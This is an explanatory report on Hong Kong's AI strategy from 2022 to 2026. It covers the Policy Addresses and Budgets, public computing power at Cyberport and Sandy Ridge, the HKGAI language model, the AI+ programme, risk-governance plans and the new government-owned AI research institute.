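# Hong Kong's AI Strategy in the Policy Addresses and Its AI Research Institute

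## The first plans, 2022 to 2024: the innovation blueprint and public computing power

Hong Kong is a city of about 7.5 million people on China's southern coast. It was a British colony until 1997 and has been a Chinese special administrative region since then. Its economy has long relied on finance, trade, shipping and professional services, and since 2022 its government has tried to add artificial intelligence (AI). The government has paid for computing power, funded a laboratory that builds local language models and created its own AI research institute. In September 2026 it announced a programme for governing the risks of AI. It first announced most of these measures in one of two yearly speeches.

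The Chief Executive (CE), who heads the Hong Kong government, sets out its plans in the Policy Address, a speech to the Legislative Council (LegCo), the city's lawmaking body. John Lee, Chief Executive since July 2022, has given five. In the Budget speech each February, the Financial Secretary sets out how the government will raise and spend its money. A promise in a Policy Address may have no funding attached until a later Budget provides it.

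Both speeches operate within "one country, two systems", the principle under which China governs Hong Kong. Beijing holds sovereignty and handles defence and foreign affairs, while Hong Kong keeps its own currency, taxes, customs border and common-law courts. Lee stresses "one country". In his 2023 address, translated in China Daily's *Full text* (2023), he said the principle's fundamental premise is to safeguard the nation's sovereignty, security and development interests. In economic policy, the city decides its own spending and writes its own technology rules, but must negotiate for things that a mainland city gets automatically. The clearest example is data, since a Hong Kong laboratory cannot simply import personal records from the mainland to train a model. In June 2023 the government signed a memorandum with mainland authorities on such transfers within the Greater Bay Area, which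 joins Hong Kong and Macao to nine mainland cities. By April 2026 officials had processed more than 150 standard contracts for data moving from the mainland to Hong Kong, according to Cheung (2026), in *Accelerating AI and Digital Economy Development in Hong Kong*.

Two bodies handle most of the government's work on AI. The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, under Secretary Sun Dong, makes policy for research, technology firms and manufacturing. The Digital Policy Office is responsible for digital government, data and information technology. Lee announced the office in 2023 as a merger of the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer and the Efficiency Office. It has since issued the government's guideline on generative AI.

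### The 2022 address and the Blueprint

Lee's first address, published by the Hong Kong government as *CE's speech in delivering "The Chief Executive's 2022 Policy Address" to LegCo* (2022), has five paragraphs on innovation and technology. They mention AI once, in a list of industries from which Hong Kong hoped to attract companies. The list includes "artificial intelligence and data science" alongside industries such as life and health technology, advanced manufacturing and new energy. Lee wanted at least 100 promising or well-known technology firms, including at least 20 leaders in their field, to set up or expand in the city within five years and bring more than HK$10 billion (about US$1.3 billion) of investment.

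None of the new money in those paragraphs was set aside specifically for AI. The largest item, a HK$10 billion scheme to match other funding for at least 100 university teams with the potential to become start-ups, was open to any field. AI also had no numerical target, whereas the number of smart production lines was to rise from about 30 to more than 130 in five years.

The effort to attract companies soon looked successful. In October 2023 Lee reported that the office in charge had approached more than 200 firms, and that 30 of them were planning to settle or expand in Hong Kong and invest about HK$30 billion. That is three times the investment he had asked for over five years. But these were still only plans, and Lee did not say how many of the 30 firms worked on AI.

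Lee had also promised a longer-term plan by the end of 2022, and the government published it on 22 December as the Hong Kong Innovation and Technology Development Blueprint. The government described it as eight strategies under four directions. The directions, which Lee had already named in October, were to strengthen the links between research and industry, enlarge the pool of technical workers, make Hong Kong a "smart city" with better digital services, and tie its technology sector into China's development. The Blueprint often uses the terms "upstream, midstream and downstream", meaning basic research, turning results into products, and production for the market.

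AI and data science remained one of a few groups of priority industries, as in the October list. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Establishment of the Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute* (2025), which asked legislators to support an AI institute, the bureau and the Digital Policy Office wrote that the Blueprint had "already prioritised" AI. The Blueprint did prioritise AI, but alongside biomedicine, manufacturing and energy.

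### How far Hong Kong has met the Blueprint's targets

The Blueprint's main targets measure innovation as a whole, so they test AI policy only indirectly. The most telling target was for total research and development (R&D) spending by business, universities and the state to reach 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2025. Spending was 1.13% of GDP in 2024 (HK$35.8 billion), up from 1.11% in 2023, according to the Hong Kong government's December 2025 release, *"Hong Kong Innovation Activities Statistics" shows continued increase*. The target was almost certainly out of reach, because spending would have had to rise by about 15% in 2025 even if the economy had not grown, and it rose by only 8.4% in 2024.

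The Blueprint's target was also lower and later than the previous administration's, which in 2017 had aimed for 1.5% by 2022 (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2022). The figure was 0.99% in 2020, and in 2024 Hong Kong was still well short of both targets.

A further aim was an even split between public and private R&D. In the Hong Kong government's *Statistics on innovation activities for 2024*, business accounts for HK$13.9 billion, about 39% of the total, universities for 56% and government for 5%. These shares are a rough guide because they show who carried out the research, who may not have paid for it, but they suggest that the private share is still below half.

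In June 2026 the government introduced a broader measure, "Total Domestic Expenditure on Innovation Activities", which adds to R&D activities such as product design, software development, pilot testing and applications to register intellectual property. On this measure Hong Kong spent HK$51.7 billion in 2024, or 1.63% of GDP, according to the government's *Coverage and statistics of "Total Domestic Expenditure on Innovation Activities" announced*. Three months later the city's first Five-Year Plan set a goal of 3% after 2030, as Xinhua's *Hong Kong eyes boost in innovation spending in 2026-2030* (2026) reported.

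There is a reasonable case for the change, since a city that wants companies to apply research should count the cost of applying it. But the new 3% and the old 1.3% are not directly comparable. If R&D keeps its present share of the wider total, 3% on the new measure would be about 2.1% on the old one, still nearly double the 2024 level.

Lee points to longer-term growth. In remarks that the South China Morning Post reported, he said that R&D spending more than doubled between 2014 and 2024 and that the sector's workforce grew by 70% to 59,000. He also counted about 4,700 start-ups, including 20 unicorns (start-ups worth at least US$1 billion). An interviewee named Chiu was more cautious, telling the public broadcaster RTHK (2026) in June 2026 that Hong Kong was still an adopter of technology and only at "a very early stage" of becoming an innovator. He thought the policies that would take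 the city into serious upstream research had begun only four or five years earlier. If he is right, the Blueprint marks the start of the effort, and the slow movement of the R&D ratio is less surprising.

### The 2023 address: AI gets a heading

The first big AI project was a supercomputing centre. The government included plans for it in the 2023-24 Budget in February 2023, and Sun Dong highlighted it at a press conference (China Daily, 2023). In his second Policy Address, on 25 October 2023, Lee said that Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, would open the centre in phases from 2024. He did not give its cost or capacity.

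The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Key initiatives relating to the ITIB* (2023) then summarised the bureau's share of the address for the public under seven policy areas. AI, previously an entry in a list, was now one of these areas, under the heading "Foster Artificial Intelligence (AI) development". The only measure under that heading was the supercomputing centre.

The 2023 address also included plans for the government to use AI itself. Lee promised more than a hundred digital-government projects from 2024, including an AI chatbot for the public enquiry line and AI to improve security in cargo areas. After a typhoon and severe floods that September, he also wanted departments to explore using AI to forecast floods and landslides. By mid-2025, according to the government, nearly half of its hundred or so projects used AI or the analysis of large data sets. That category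 is broad enough to include much ordinary software.

The largest sum relevant to AI, a new HK$10 billion scheme, was again shared with other fields. It would help companies build production facilities in life and health technology, AI and data science, advanced manufacturing or new energy. The government would contribute up to HK$200 million to a company, at a rate of one dollar for every two the company spent. The same speech included plans for a microelectronics research institute. A similar proposal for AI did not come until the February 2025 Budget.

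### The 2024 address: AI among many technologies

The February 2024 Budget provided the funding missing from Lee's 2023 address. It set aside HK$3 billion to help universities, research institutes and companies use the supercomputing centre, according to the Hong Kong government's *Industry Development*, a summary of that Budget. This was the first large sum for AI alone. The same Budget gave HK$6 billion to university institutes for life and health technology.

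The 2024 address, on 16 October, added less. Its section on innovation, in the Hong Kong government's *CE's speech in delivering "The Chief Executive's 2024 Policy Address" to LegCo* (2024), has headings for drones and other low-flying aircraft, communications, aerospace and new energy, but none for AI. The address gave the "low-altitude economy" a working group under the Deputy Financial Secretary and a list of planned pilot projects. It gave AI a share of another HK$10 billion, this time in a "fund of funds", which puts public money into investment funds that back companies. A government source told Liu, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, that the fund would have five parts, one of them for AI and robotics, and that the government hoped to attract up to HK$100 billion over a decade. Progress was slow enough that the 2025 address again listed the fund's launch among its measures.

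The smaller items of 2024 were more about rules. Lee said the government would propose changes to copyright law in 2025 with AI development in mind, and that the financial services bureau would soon publish its position on AI in financial markets. Both count as early steps in AI regulation, though each covered only one area of law or business.

AI's prominence did not rise steadily across the three speeches. It gained a project in 2023 but was again one item in a list in 2024. The change in 2024 was practical, as the computing centre opened and the government began to subsidise its use.

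### The supercomputing centre at Cyberport

Cyberport houses more than 2,300 digital technology companies, according to Brand Hong Kong (2026), the government's promotional service. The argument for placing a public computing centre there is that the public sector can buy machines that a start-up or university department can seldom afford, and many users can then share them. Training and running large AI models takes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and centres of this kind often need thousands of the most powerful ones, as Deloitte's *Executive Summary of the Report on the Feasibility Study* (2024) explained.

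The computing power of such a centre is usually measured in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS). One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion (10^15) calculations a second on numbers with a decimal point. The first phase at Cyberport was to provide about 300 PFLOPS, according to The Standard's *Supercomputing center nears debut*.

If a language model takes 10^24 calculations to train, the whole first phase, running at its theoretical peak with no other users, would need 10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^17), or about 3.3 million seconds, which is 39 days. Real jobs run well below the peak, and a shared centre always has more than one customer. A machine of this size is therefore well suited to adapting existing models or training small, specialised ones, but it would be slow for building a very large model from scratch. The government expects to have much more computing power, 180,000 PFLOPS, by 2032 at Sandy Ridge, a site near the mainland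 border.

On the day of the 2023 address, Cyberport (2023) said that it would open the centre in phases in 2024. The centre began work at the end of that year, so the government and its technology park only just kept their promise.

### The AI Subsidy Scheme

The AI Subsidy Scheme uses HK$3 billion from the 2024 Budget to help users pay for computing time at the centre. Applications opened in October 2024, and the scheme runs for three years. It serves local universities and other institutions, research centres, companies and government departments. Users with approved projects pay part of the price, and the scheme covers the rest. Because the money is tied to projects, the scheme's effect depends on how many good applications come in and how fast officials process them.

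Hong Kong's Information Services Department reported in *資助人工智能研發 成果轉化惠民* (2026) that the government had approved more than 30 projects by September 2026, nearly two years in. It did not say there how much money had been committed to them. If those projects had used the entire HK$3 billion, they would have cost close to HK$100 million each. That is a lot for rented computing time, so either the projects are very large or much of the money was still unspent. Lee nonetheless added HK$1 billion in his 2026 address to support the new AI institute.

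Two projects show how the subsidised computing is used. An AI and robotics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Hong Kong institute has built a medical model that handles both images and text. The centre's director, Liu Hongbin, said that hospitals in Hong Kong already use the model, and that it greatly reduces the time needed to write surgical reports and also shortens ultrasound scans of the heart. The other project is a "sandbox" run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, where banks test generative AI under supervision. An official there said that reports on suspicious transactions now take 30% to 80% less time, and that a risk analysis that used to take a day now takes minutes.

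These results are useful if they hold up in daily practice, but both accounts come from people in charge of the projects, speaking at an event that the Digital Policy Office and Cyberport organised. The companies that praised the centre in December 2025 were also guests at a Cyberport event. *HK's AI supercomputing center boosts firms' efficiency, service quality* (Li, 2025) reported that access to the centre had sped up their research and operations. All these claims may still be true, but a hospital's own comparison of waiting times before and after would be much stronger evidence.

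### HKGAI and HKChat

The government also funds AI models. Its InnoHK programme supports research laboratories that bring local and foreign scientists together. One of the programme's clusters, with 16 laboratories and more than 1,300 staff, works on AI and robotics. The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI) grew out of this cluster and was less than two years old in July 2025. In February 2025 it released HKGAI V1, which the government calls Hong Kong's first large language model. Such models learn from large amounts of text how to produce text.

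The public uses the model through applications built on it. HKChat is a general assistant that the Digital Policy Office advertises as an "AI Buddy for Hong Kong Citizens". HKMeeting and HKPilot are related products. In June 2026 HKGAI announced a third version of its model, HKGAI-V3, with "agentic" abilities, meaning it can carry out tasks in several steps with less prompting.

HKChat had more than 720,000 users in May 2026, by Cheung's figures, and more than 740,000 six weeks later, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Harnessing the Power of AI for a Smarter Economy* (2026). If every user were a resident, that would be about one person in ten, a respectable number for a local product with global competitors. But the total could include everyone who tried HKChat once, and there is no daily figure to compare it with. For iAM Smart, the government's digital identity app, Cheung gave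 both: 4.4 million registered users and daily usage of about 180,000, a more than 20-fold difference.

Officials were less satisfied with the wider research effort than with the user numbers. In their July 2025 paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the bureau and the Digital Policy Office listed the computing centre, the subsidy and HKGAI V1 as milestones, but conceded that funding research project by project had left Hong Kong's resources "relatively dispersed". They wrote that no institute had the job of coordinating government, universities, industry and investors, and that this had limited what AI research in the city could achieve.

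## The "AI+" programme, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, two months after officials conceded that Hong Kong's research resources were dispersed, Lee made AI a much higher priority. In his fourth address, the Hong Kong Government's *The Chief Executive's 2025 Policy Address* (2025), he promised to "step up the promotion of AI as a core industry". He called the policy "AI+", meaning that AI should spread through existing industries and public services.

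The 2025 address proposed a wider range of government action on AI. It gave AI and data science their own heading and eleven paragraphs, covering researchers, investment, data, land for computing and a long list of uses. The 2022 address had mentioned AI once. But ten paragraphs earlier, the 2025 address still listed AI as one of several emerging sectors, alongside advanced manufacturing, life and health technology and new energy. Lee attached no tax rate, licence or legal status to the term "core industry". The eleven paragraphs also set no target for AI's output, jobs or share of the economy, so it will be hard to judge whether AI has become a core industry.

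Lee gave AI+ two aims, "industries for AI" and "AI for industries". He did not define them, but the measures that follow make their meaning fairly clear. "Industries for AI" covers what AI developers need. Lee wanted to recruit researchers, have the government's investment company put money into AI firms, and let mainland data cross the border for research at a technology park beside Shenzhen. "AI for industries" covers everyone else's use of AI. Lee's examples include subsidies for AI on private building sites, more banks in the Monetary Authority's testing programme, and AI analysis of tissue samples in hospitals.

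The Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, similarly grouped computing power, research subsidies and the city's nearly one thousand AI companies as the supply side in a June 2026 blog post, *AI+與產業發展策略委員會組成*.

### Where the money goes

Two of the programmes each have a budget of HK$3 billion. The AI Subsidy Scheme pays for computing time. The Frontier Technology Research Support Scheme helps publicly funded universities bring leading researchers to Hong Kong for basic research in "AI and other fields", so some of its money will go to research outside AI.

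In its February 2026 Budget, the Hong Kong Government set aside HK$100 million for technology in its own departments, and TVB News' *Budget 2026/27* reported another HK$50 million for public courses and competitions. In October, Sun Dong told legislators that the AI Subsidy Scheme would receive a further HK$1 billion, according to 香港商報's *林定國：將成立專責小組 研究運用AI產品造成損害的法律責任* (2026).

| Sum | Scheme | Purpose |
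|---|---|---|
| HK$3 billion | AI Subsidy Scheme | Computing time for approved projects |
| HK$3 billion | Frontier Technology Research Support Scheme | University researchers in AI and other fields |
| HK$1 billion | The Institute | Setting up the AI research institute |
| HK$1 billion | Addition to the AI Subsidy Scheme | Frontier technology and innovation |
| HK$100 million | Budget allocation for departments | Technology from industry for government use |
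| HK$50 million | Budget allocation for public training | AI courses and competitions |

Lee gave AI more prominence in his 2025 address but announced little new money for it. He mentioned two large sums in the AI section, but the government had already announced the scheme for researchers, and the Institute's HK$1 billion came from the February 2025 Budget.

### AI inside the government

Lee set up an AI Efficacy Enhancement Team to help government departments use AI. Cheuk Wing-hing, the Deputy Chief Secretary for Administration, leads it. Sun Dong is a deputy leader, and the Commissioner for Digital Policy is secretary general. Lee also wanted a second deputy leader, from the private sector.

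The team works with each department to identify what needs reform, starting with those that deal most with the public. Its job includes redesigning old procedures as well as adding software to them. The redesign matters because an unnecessary form wastes time even when software fills it in. As evidence that AI could help, Lee cited the 1823 public enquiry line, where software recognises callers' speech and drafts written replies. He said this had cut processing time by about 30%.

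The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Key initiatives relating to Promoting AI use in public services under ITIB* (2025) added help for departments to launch "AI flagship projects" and a planned "AI Tool Box" of shared software for data analysis, customer service and documents, which would save each department from buying its own. Some of the technology may come from the mainland's largest suppliers. The Hong Kong government reported that Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei sent representatives to a session on AI in the civil service that the Digital Policy Office hosted in August 2026.

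In an October 2026 progress report, the acting Commissioner for Digital Policy described the team's first 30 projects as 已落實, according to 陳 (2026) in *數字辦辦第二場AI賦能政務論壇*, on the news site METROHK. The term can mean that departments have put the projects into operation or only that they have settled on them, which would be much less progress after one year. If the Budget's HK$100 million went entirely to these 30 projects, each would get about HK$3.3 million, enough to adapt existing software but not to develop a large model.

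Lee's 2026 address added a much more ambitious project, an "AI city brain" that would combine data from many departments to help run the city and respond to emergencies. Eric Chan, the Chief Secretary for Administration and the government's second most senior official, leads the working group, which first met on 4 December 2026, according to *AI城市大腦系統工作組首次開會* (2026). The system will start in the Security Bureau's emergency monitoring centre. Officials want a main screen for extreme weather ready before the 2027 typhoon season, the first stage complete in the first quarter of 2028, and emergency-related data from 1823 connected by the third quarter.

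### The AI+ committee and public training

For the private sector, Chan announced a Committee on AI+ and Industry Development Strategy in his 2026 Budget, with himself as chairman. Its members are experts, academics and industry representatives. China Daily (2026) reported that they would begin with life and health technology and "embodied AI", which is AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. By June the committee had its members, and Chan expected it to meet for the first time that month.

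Chan's example of embodied AI was a shop that a mainland robotics company was about to open on the Hung Hom waterfront. It would be the company's first fully automated store outside the mainland, with a robot manager serving customers in several languages. The government's investment company had brought the firm to Hong Kong, and Chan wrote that the firm chose the city for its international visibility and openness to new technology. These are plausible strengths for Hong Kong, which has few factories but many visitors, though one shop does more to display the technology than to build an industry.

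The committee's task is strategy, and Chan announced no separate fund for it, so its influence will depend on whether he puts its advice into his Budgets. Because of his position, the committee can get its advice into the Budget more easily than an outside panel could, but it is also less independent of the official whose spending it advises on.

Most residents are likely to encounter AI+ through training. Besides the HK$50 million for courses, the government planned to turn the Employees Retraining Board into "Upskill Hong Kong", with AI among its subjects. In his 2026 address, Lee promised more than 200 courses and activities by the first quarter of 2028. The Digital Policy Office already runs a free programme for employers on using AI safely, together with the city's internet registration company. By October 2026, the programme had recorded about 14,000 attendances and produced about 1,200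 template policies for firms, according to 陳 (2026), in *立會九題：政府推計劃助企業安全用AI*.

Attendances are counted per session, so someone who takes three sessions counts three times. Even if every attendance were a different worker, the total would be less than 0.4% of a labour force of about 3.8 million. The 1,200 policies may be more useful, because each can set rules for a whole firm if the firm adopts it.

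### Sandy Ridge and the "36 times" figure

The largest supply-side promise is the data centre site at Sandy Ridge. In 2025 Lee said the government would put about 10 hectares there out to tender for a cluster of data facilities. By June 2026 construction had begun, and Chan expected the site to provide 180,000 PFLOPS by 2032. He put the whole city's computing power at 5,000 PFLOPS, which is the basis for the claim that Sandy Ridge will provide 36 times Hong Kong's present computing power.

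The arithmetic is right, but it compares one site in 2032 with the whole city in 2026. A 36-fold increase in six years means growth of about 82% a year. Part of that would come from better chips, since a site opening in stages can install a newer generation each time. Chan also did not say which kind of calculation he was counting. AI chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, so the same machine can have several PFLOPS ratings.

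An Nvidia H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, delivers about one PFLOPS at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that precision, Sandy Ridge would match roughly 180,000 H100s. At its theoretical peak, the site would take about an hour and a half to train a model that needs 10^24 calculations. If the site reaches its planned size, Hong Kong could train large models from scratch, which it can now do only slowly.

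Because the government chose to tender the land, most of the investment should come from the winning bidder and its customers, not from the public schemes for AI. The 2032 figure therefore depends on commercial demand. It also depends on which chips the operator can get, because US export controls on advanced chips cover Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Sun told legislators in October 2026 that the first stage would open in mid-2027 at the earliest.

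### The seven risk areas of the 2026 address

Lee had said in 2025 that AI development "must be steered by safety and driven by application". Government systems would go through repeated testing and audits. But he offered no programme for the risks that AI poses outside government until his address of 16 September 2026, the last of his current term. The next day he said that AI already helped with almost half of his own work, but that users must strictly limit the sensitive information they enter, according to *李家超：規管AI風險並推科技發展* (陳, 2026).

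Lee named seven areas for action. Vin (2026), in *政府數字辦將設立 AI 專員 應對 AI 新挑戰 打擊深偽投資騙局*, on the technology site unwire.hk, described what the government plans in them:

1. Crime: a subcommittee of the Law Reform Commission, which recommends changes to Hong Kong's laws, is reviewing crimes that people commit with the help of computers. It will consult the public on fraud and on pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. The government also wants a legal power to have likely financial scams removed from the internet, and planned to consult on that before the end of 2026.
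2. Young users: schools will teach pupils to use AI carefully, and a task force will study the risks that children face on social media, including in their exchanges with AI.
3. Ethics: companies selling AI to the government will have to declare that their products meet its safety and ethical requirements. The Digital Policy Office will also work with industry bodies on ethical frameworks.
4. Safe use in industry: the government wants businesses in every sector to adopt AI in a safe and orderly way. This is the vaguest of the seven, and overlaps with the training that employers can already get.
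5. Liability: officials will study who should pay when an AI product causes an accident or other damage, and whether a code or a law should settle the matter.
6. AI agents: the government will issue safety guidelines for agentic systems in 2027. It had already acted on its own machines. In March 2026 unwire.hk reported that the Digital Policy Office had barred civil servants from installing OpenClaw, one such agent, on government computers.
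7. Employment: the Labour and Welfare Bureau will include the effects of AI in its forecasts of the workforce and plan training to match.

The list mainly covers harms that residents already know. For example, fake investment videos showing Lee or Elon Musk had circulated online before the address. Of the seven areas, the one on agents comes closest to the concern that an AI system might cause harm through its own actions, without a criminal or careless user involved.

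### Coordination, the AI Commissioner and government purchasing

Lee put the Chief Secretary in charge of the whole programme. This makes sense because the seven areas fall to bureaus responsible for education, labour, finance, justice and technology, and none can give orders to the others. Eric Chan's coordinating group first met in November 2026, two months after the address (陳, *AI風險管治工作組首次會議召開*, 2026). Chan said the group would review the risks and study suitable rules while the government speeds up the use of AI (東方財富網, *香港召開AI风险管治统筹工作组首次会议*, 2026).

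An AI Commissioner in the Digital Policy Office will do part of the daily work. Vin (2026) reported in *施政報告設 AI 專員一職 D4 級月薪逾 26 萬元 常秘：人才不用擔心* that the post pays between HK$262,125 and HK$278,200 a month and is open to both civil servants and outsiders. An unnamed government source said open recruitment would begin in the second quarter of 2027. Lee's term ends on 30 June 2027, so the next administration will probably decide how much the commissioner can do.

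The job also combines two aims that may conflict. The commissioner is to advise on both the growth of the AI industry and its risks and, according to the same source, to oversee the Institute. A duty to help AI companies grow gives the commissioner a reason to be lenient with them, although one person can pursue both aims, and an adviser who knows the industry may write better rules. The plans described so far also give the commissioner no power to punish anyone.

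Government purchasing gives officials more immediate leverage. Lee said that the Digital Policy Office would require strict declarations for any AI product the government buys, and would share its experience more formally if the system worked, according to Hong Kong's Information Services Department. This needs no new law, because a supplier must sign to get the contract and could lose it for a false declaration. However, the requirement applies only to government contracts, and a supplier's own statement is weaker evidence than an outside test. The Institute plans to offer safety assessments and could provide such tests.

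### The legal review

In 2025 Lee promised a working group under the Department of Justice to review the legislation needed "to support a wider application of AI". The wording suggests that the main concern at first was laws that hindered the use of AI. The group started work in March 2026, and by September Lee had also given it protective tasks.

After the address, Paul Lam, the Secretary for Justice, explained the work on crime, children and liability, in which his department has a leading part. The government will wait for the Law Reform Commission's recommendations before it drafts a law on deepfakes. The task force on children will consider both legislation and administrative measures. The working group on liability will check whether existing law is adequate, Hong Kong's Information Services Department reported.

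Liability is legally the hardest of these questions. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the manufacturer that installed it, the business that used the robot or nobody who can be identified. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care, which can be difficult when even the developer cannot explain why the system acted as it did.

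On 2 December 2026, Lam said that the working group had completed an initial review of more than 600 existing laws and that the government was considering new or amended legislation, according to 東方财富网's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026). Nine months is quick for an initial review of that size, but Lam gave no date for a bill.

### Guidelines or binding rules

The government generally prefers guidance. In April 2026 the Digital Policy Office (2026) argued for a flexible, risk-based framework and against strict regulation that treats every use of AI alike. The office already has an Ethical AI Framework, which *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance* (Cheung, 2026) divides into a governance structure, principles, a practice guide and an impact assessment.

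This approach makes sense because a chatbot that recommends restaurants and a program that helps diagnose cancer need different safeguards, and officials can revise a guideline much faster than a law. Existing law also covers many harms, since fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI. In October, when legislators asked for age-based guidance for children until the review was finished, Lam replied that law was one option, but that handbooks for pupils, teachers and parents would be more flexible.

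Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank founded by former Chief Executive Tung Chee-hwa, called for binding rules and measurable targets in February 2026. The case for binding rules is strongest where the people causing harm do not want to cooperate. A bank may follow a voluntary code to protect its reputation, but a criminal who makes a deepfake of a minister will ignore it. A guideline also gives an injured person no new right to compensation. Without measurable targets, a government can report meetings and courses as progress while the harm continues.

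A commentary in China Daily (2025) welcomed the legal working group but urged companies to adopt the Digital Policy Office's ethical principles in the meantime, because AI was developing faster than legislation. The government has largely followed this course, which is reasonable as long as the legislation arrives.

The 2026 address only partly meets the demand for binding rules. The purchasing declarations will bind suppliers through their contracts, and the proposed power to remove scams would bind others if it became law. A deepfake law may follow the Law Reform Commission's study. The government has also promised to investigate whether new rules are needed for children and liability, and to provide guidelines for agents.

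The address is weaker on targets. The programme's figures are mostly deadlines and counts of activity, such as the 200 courses. Targets for results could include a reduction in the money residents lose to deepfake fraud, a maximum time for removing a reported scam, or the share of government AI systems that an outside body has tested. The government could set any of these without waiting for a new law.

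## The AI Research and Development Institute, from Budget item to opening

Officials proposed the Institute to address the dispersed research effort they described to legislators in July 2025. It is a wholly government-owned company with HK$1 billion of public money for its first five years. On 3 December 2026 Lee said it would begin operating that month.

### The timetable

Paul Chan, the Financial Secretary, announced the Institute in his Budget on 26 February 2025. He set aside the HK$1 billion and put the Digital Policy Office in charge of establishing the Institute, according to *$1b set aside for AI R&D institute* (2025). In the Hong Kong Government's *Budget Speech*, he also promised to develop AI "as a core industry", the phrase Lee made prominent seven months later.

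Legislators had already discussed the proposal for the Institute and were days away from voting on its funding when Lee gave his 2025 Policy Address. In February 2026, TVB News and China Daily (2026) both mistakenly traced the Institute to that address.

The day after the Budget, technology secretary Sun Dong gave the first start date for the Institute, saying it could begin work "as early as next year", according to RTHK's *'AI R&D institute could open as early as next year'* (2025). He hoped to have the funding by the middle of 2025, according to The Standard's *AI institute may be up and running next year*. LegCo's Finance Committee approved the funding on 26 September, about three months later than he had hoped.

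The government announced the board of directors in March 2026. Kevin Choi, the most senior civil servant in Sun's bureau, told Liu in *New research institute to ramp up efforts* that he hoped the board would first meet in April or May. Meanwhile, the official start date had become "the second half of 2026". In July, Sun promised only that the Institute would start within the year.

Lee narrowed this to December in a speech at a business summit (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026). He gave no exact day, and by 5 December the government had not announced an opening. If the Institute starts by the end of the month, the government will have met all of these dates.

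The Institute may do little research when it first opens, because officials planned to hire the chief executive and a small administrative team before filling the other posts in stages. The first research grants or the first project with a company would be better signs than the opening that the Institute is working.

### What the Institute will do

In a July 2025 paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, officials gave the Institute five public functions. It is to promote advanced research by bringing government, universities and laboratories together, and to help industries such as healthcare, law and finance use the results. Its other functions are to advise the government on AI rules, computing and data; to attract foreign researchers and take part in international exchanges; and to train people and improve public understanding of AI.

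The first two functions cover what the government calls upstream research and midstream and downstream transformation. Upstream, a university team might find a better way for a model to process spoken Cantonese. Midstream, engineers might turn the method into a prototype that takes notes during a medical consultation, and test it with doctors. Downstream, a company would sell the finished product to hospitals and maintain it. Projects often fail in the midstream stage, when the work is too practical for a research grant but still too risky for most investors.

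For upstream research, officials recommended an academic committee of leading international AI scholars to choose the Institute's research topics and advise other public funders, including the Innovation and Technology Commission, on theirs. The Institute may also appoint fellows from Hong Kong and abroad to lead its major projects.

Much of the research will take place outside the Institute. It will fund projects at local universities and research institutions, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development and the "AI for All"* (2026). For the later stages, it will set up a platform to match companies that need an AI product with developers that can supply one. A hospital or property manager could describe a problem on the platform without knowing which of Hong Kong's nearly one thousand AI companies might solve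 it.

### The budget and how it compares

The HK$1 billion covers setting up the Institute and running it from the 2026-27 financial year to 2030-31. Officials said the money would pay for staff, research, equipment, rent and office costs. They gave no amount for any of these in the July paper and left the detailed budget to the board.

Tony Wong, then Commissioner for Digital Policy, told legislators that the Institute would have about 50 staff, around a quarter of them researchers. Each researcher would earn more than HK$1.1 million a year and the chief executive more than HK$4 million, according to RTHK's *Legco approves HK$1bn for setting up AI R&D body* (2025). At those salaries, the chief executive and 12 or 13 researchers would cost about HK$18 million a year. Even if each of the other staff cost HK$1 million, the total would be about HK$55 million, a little over a quarter of the average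 yearly budget of HK$200 million. That would leave a substantial sum for grants, equipment and joint projects. With so few researchers of its own, the Institute will probably matter more as a funder and coordinator than as a laboratory.

The government had spent none of the money by 31 March 2026. The Hong Kong Government's *Head 47 — Government Secretariat* shows planned spending for 2026-27 on the programme that includes the Institute rising by HK$555 million from the year before, mainly because of the Institute. The first year's payment was therefore probably well above HK$200 million. The financial year ends on 31 March, so an institute that opens in December has at most four months to use the money, and some of the spending will almost certainly move to later years.

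The budget is respectable for a city. In 2024 the British government committed £100 million over five years, also roughly HK$1 billion, to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The United Kingdom has about nine times Hong Kong's population, although the Turing Institute also raises money from other sources. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is much better funded, with a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, more than three times Hong Kong's yearly average. Either sum would cover only a small part of building the most advanced models, which costs the largest companies billions of US dollars.

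### Earning its own money

Officials expect the HK$1 billion to run out within five years and want the Institute to pay for itself eventually. They hoped it could bring in about HK$300 million by its third year. If that is a yearly figure, it is one and a half times the average annual grant, which would be remarkable for such a young organisation. If it is a three-year total, it averages HK$100 million a year, which is still demanding for a staff of 50.

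The income could come from patents, training, consulting, products and a share of the profits from joint projects. Officials also counted government-commissioned research as "non-governmental" funding. The Institute could therefore break even while depending heavily on public contracts. Legislators would need to know how much of its income comes from private customers to judge whether it has really become self-financing.

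The need to earn money could also pull the Institute away from upstream research, which rarely produces income within three years, and towards work that pays sooner, such as consulting for banks. A useful contract with a hospital can both benefit the public and bring in income, but the board will have to protect some money for research that no customer has asked for.

The performance targets could help if they reward more than income. The Institute must draw up indicators, which its board will endorse, for the quality and influence of its research, for recruiting and training people, for getting technology into industry, and for international cooperation and reputation. Officials named these areas in July 2025 without giving numbers. The number of products still in use after two years would be a more informative target than the number of partnership agreements, which would be easy to meet.

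### The board and its powers

The government appoints the board, which sets the Institute's strategy and supervises the chief executive. The board has 14 members, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute*. Two are officials, the Permanent Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry and the Commissioner for Digital Policy, who may each send a representative. The other 12 serve two-year terms ending in March 2028.

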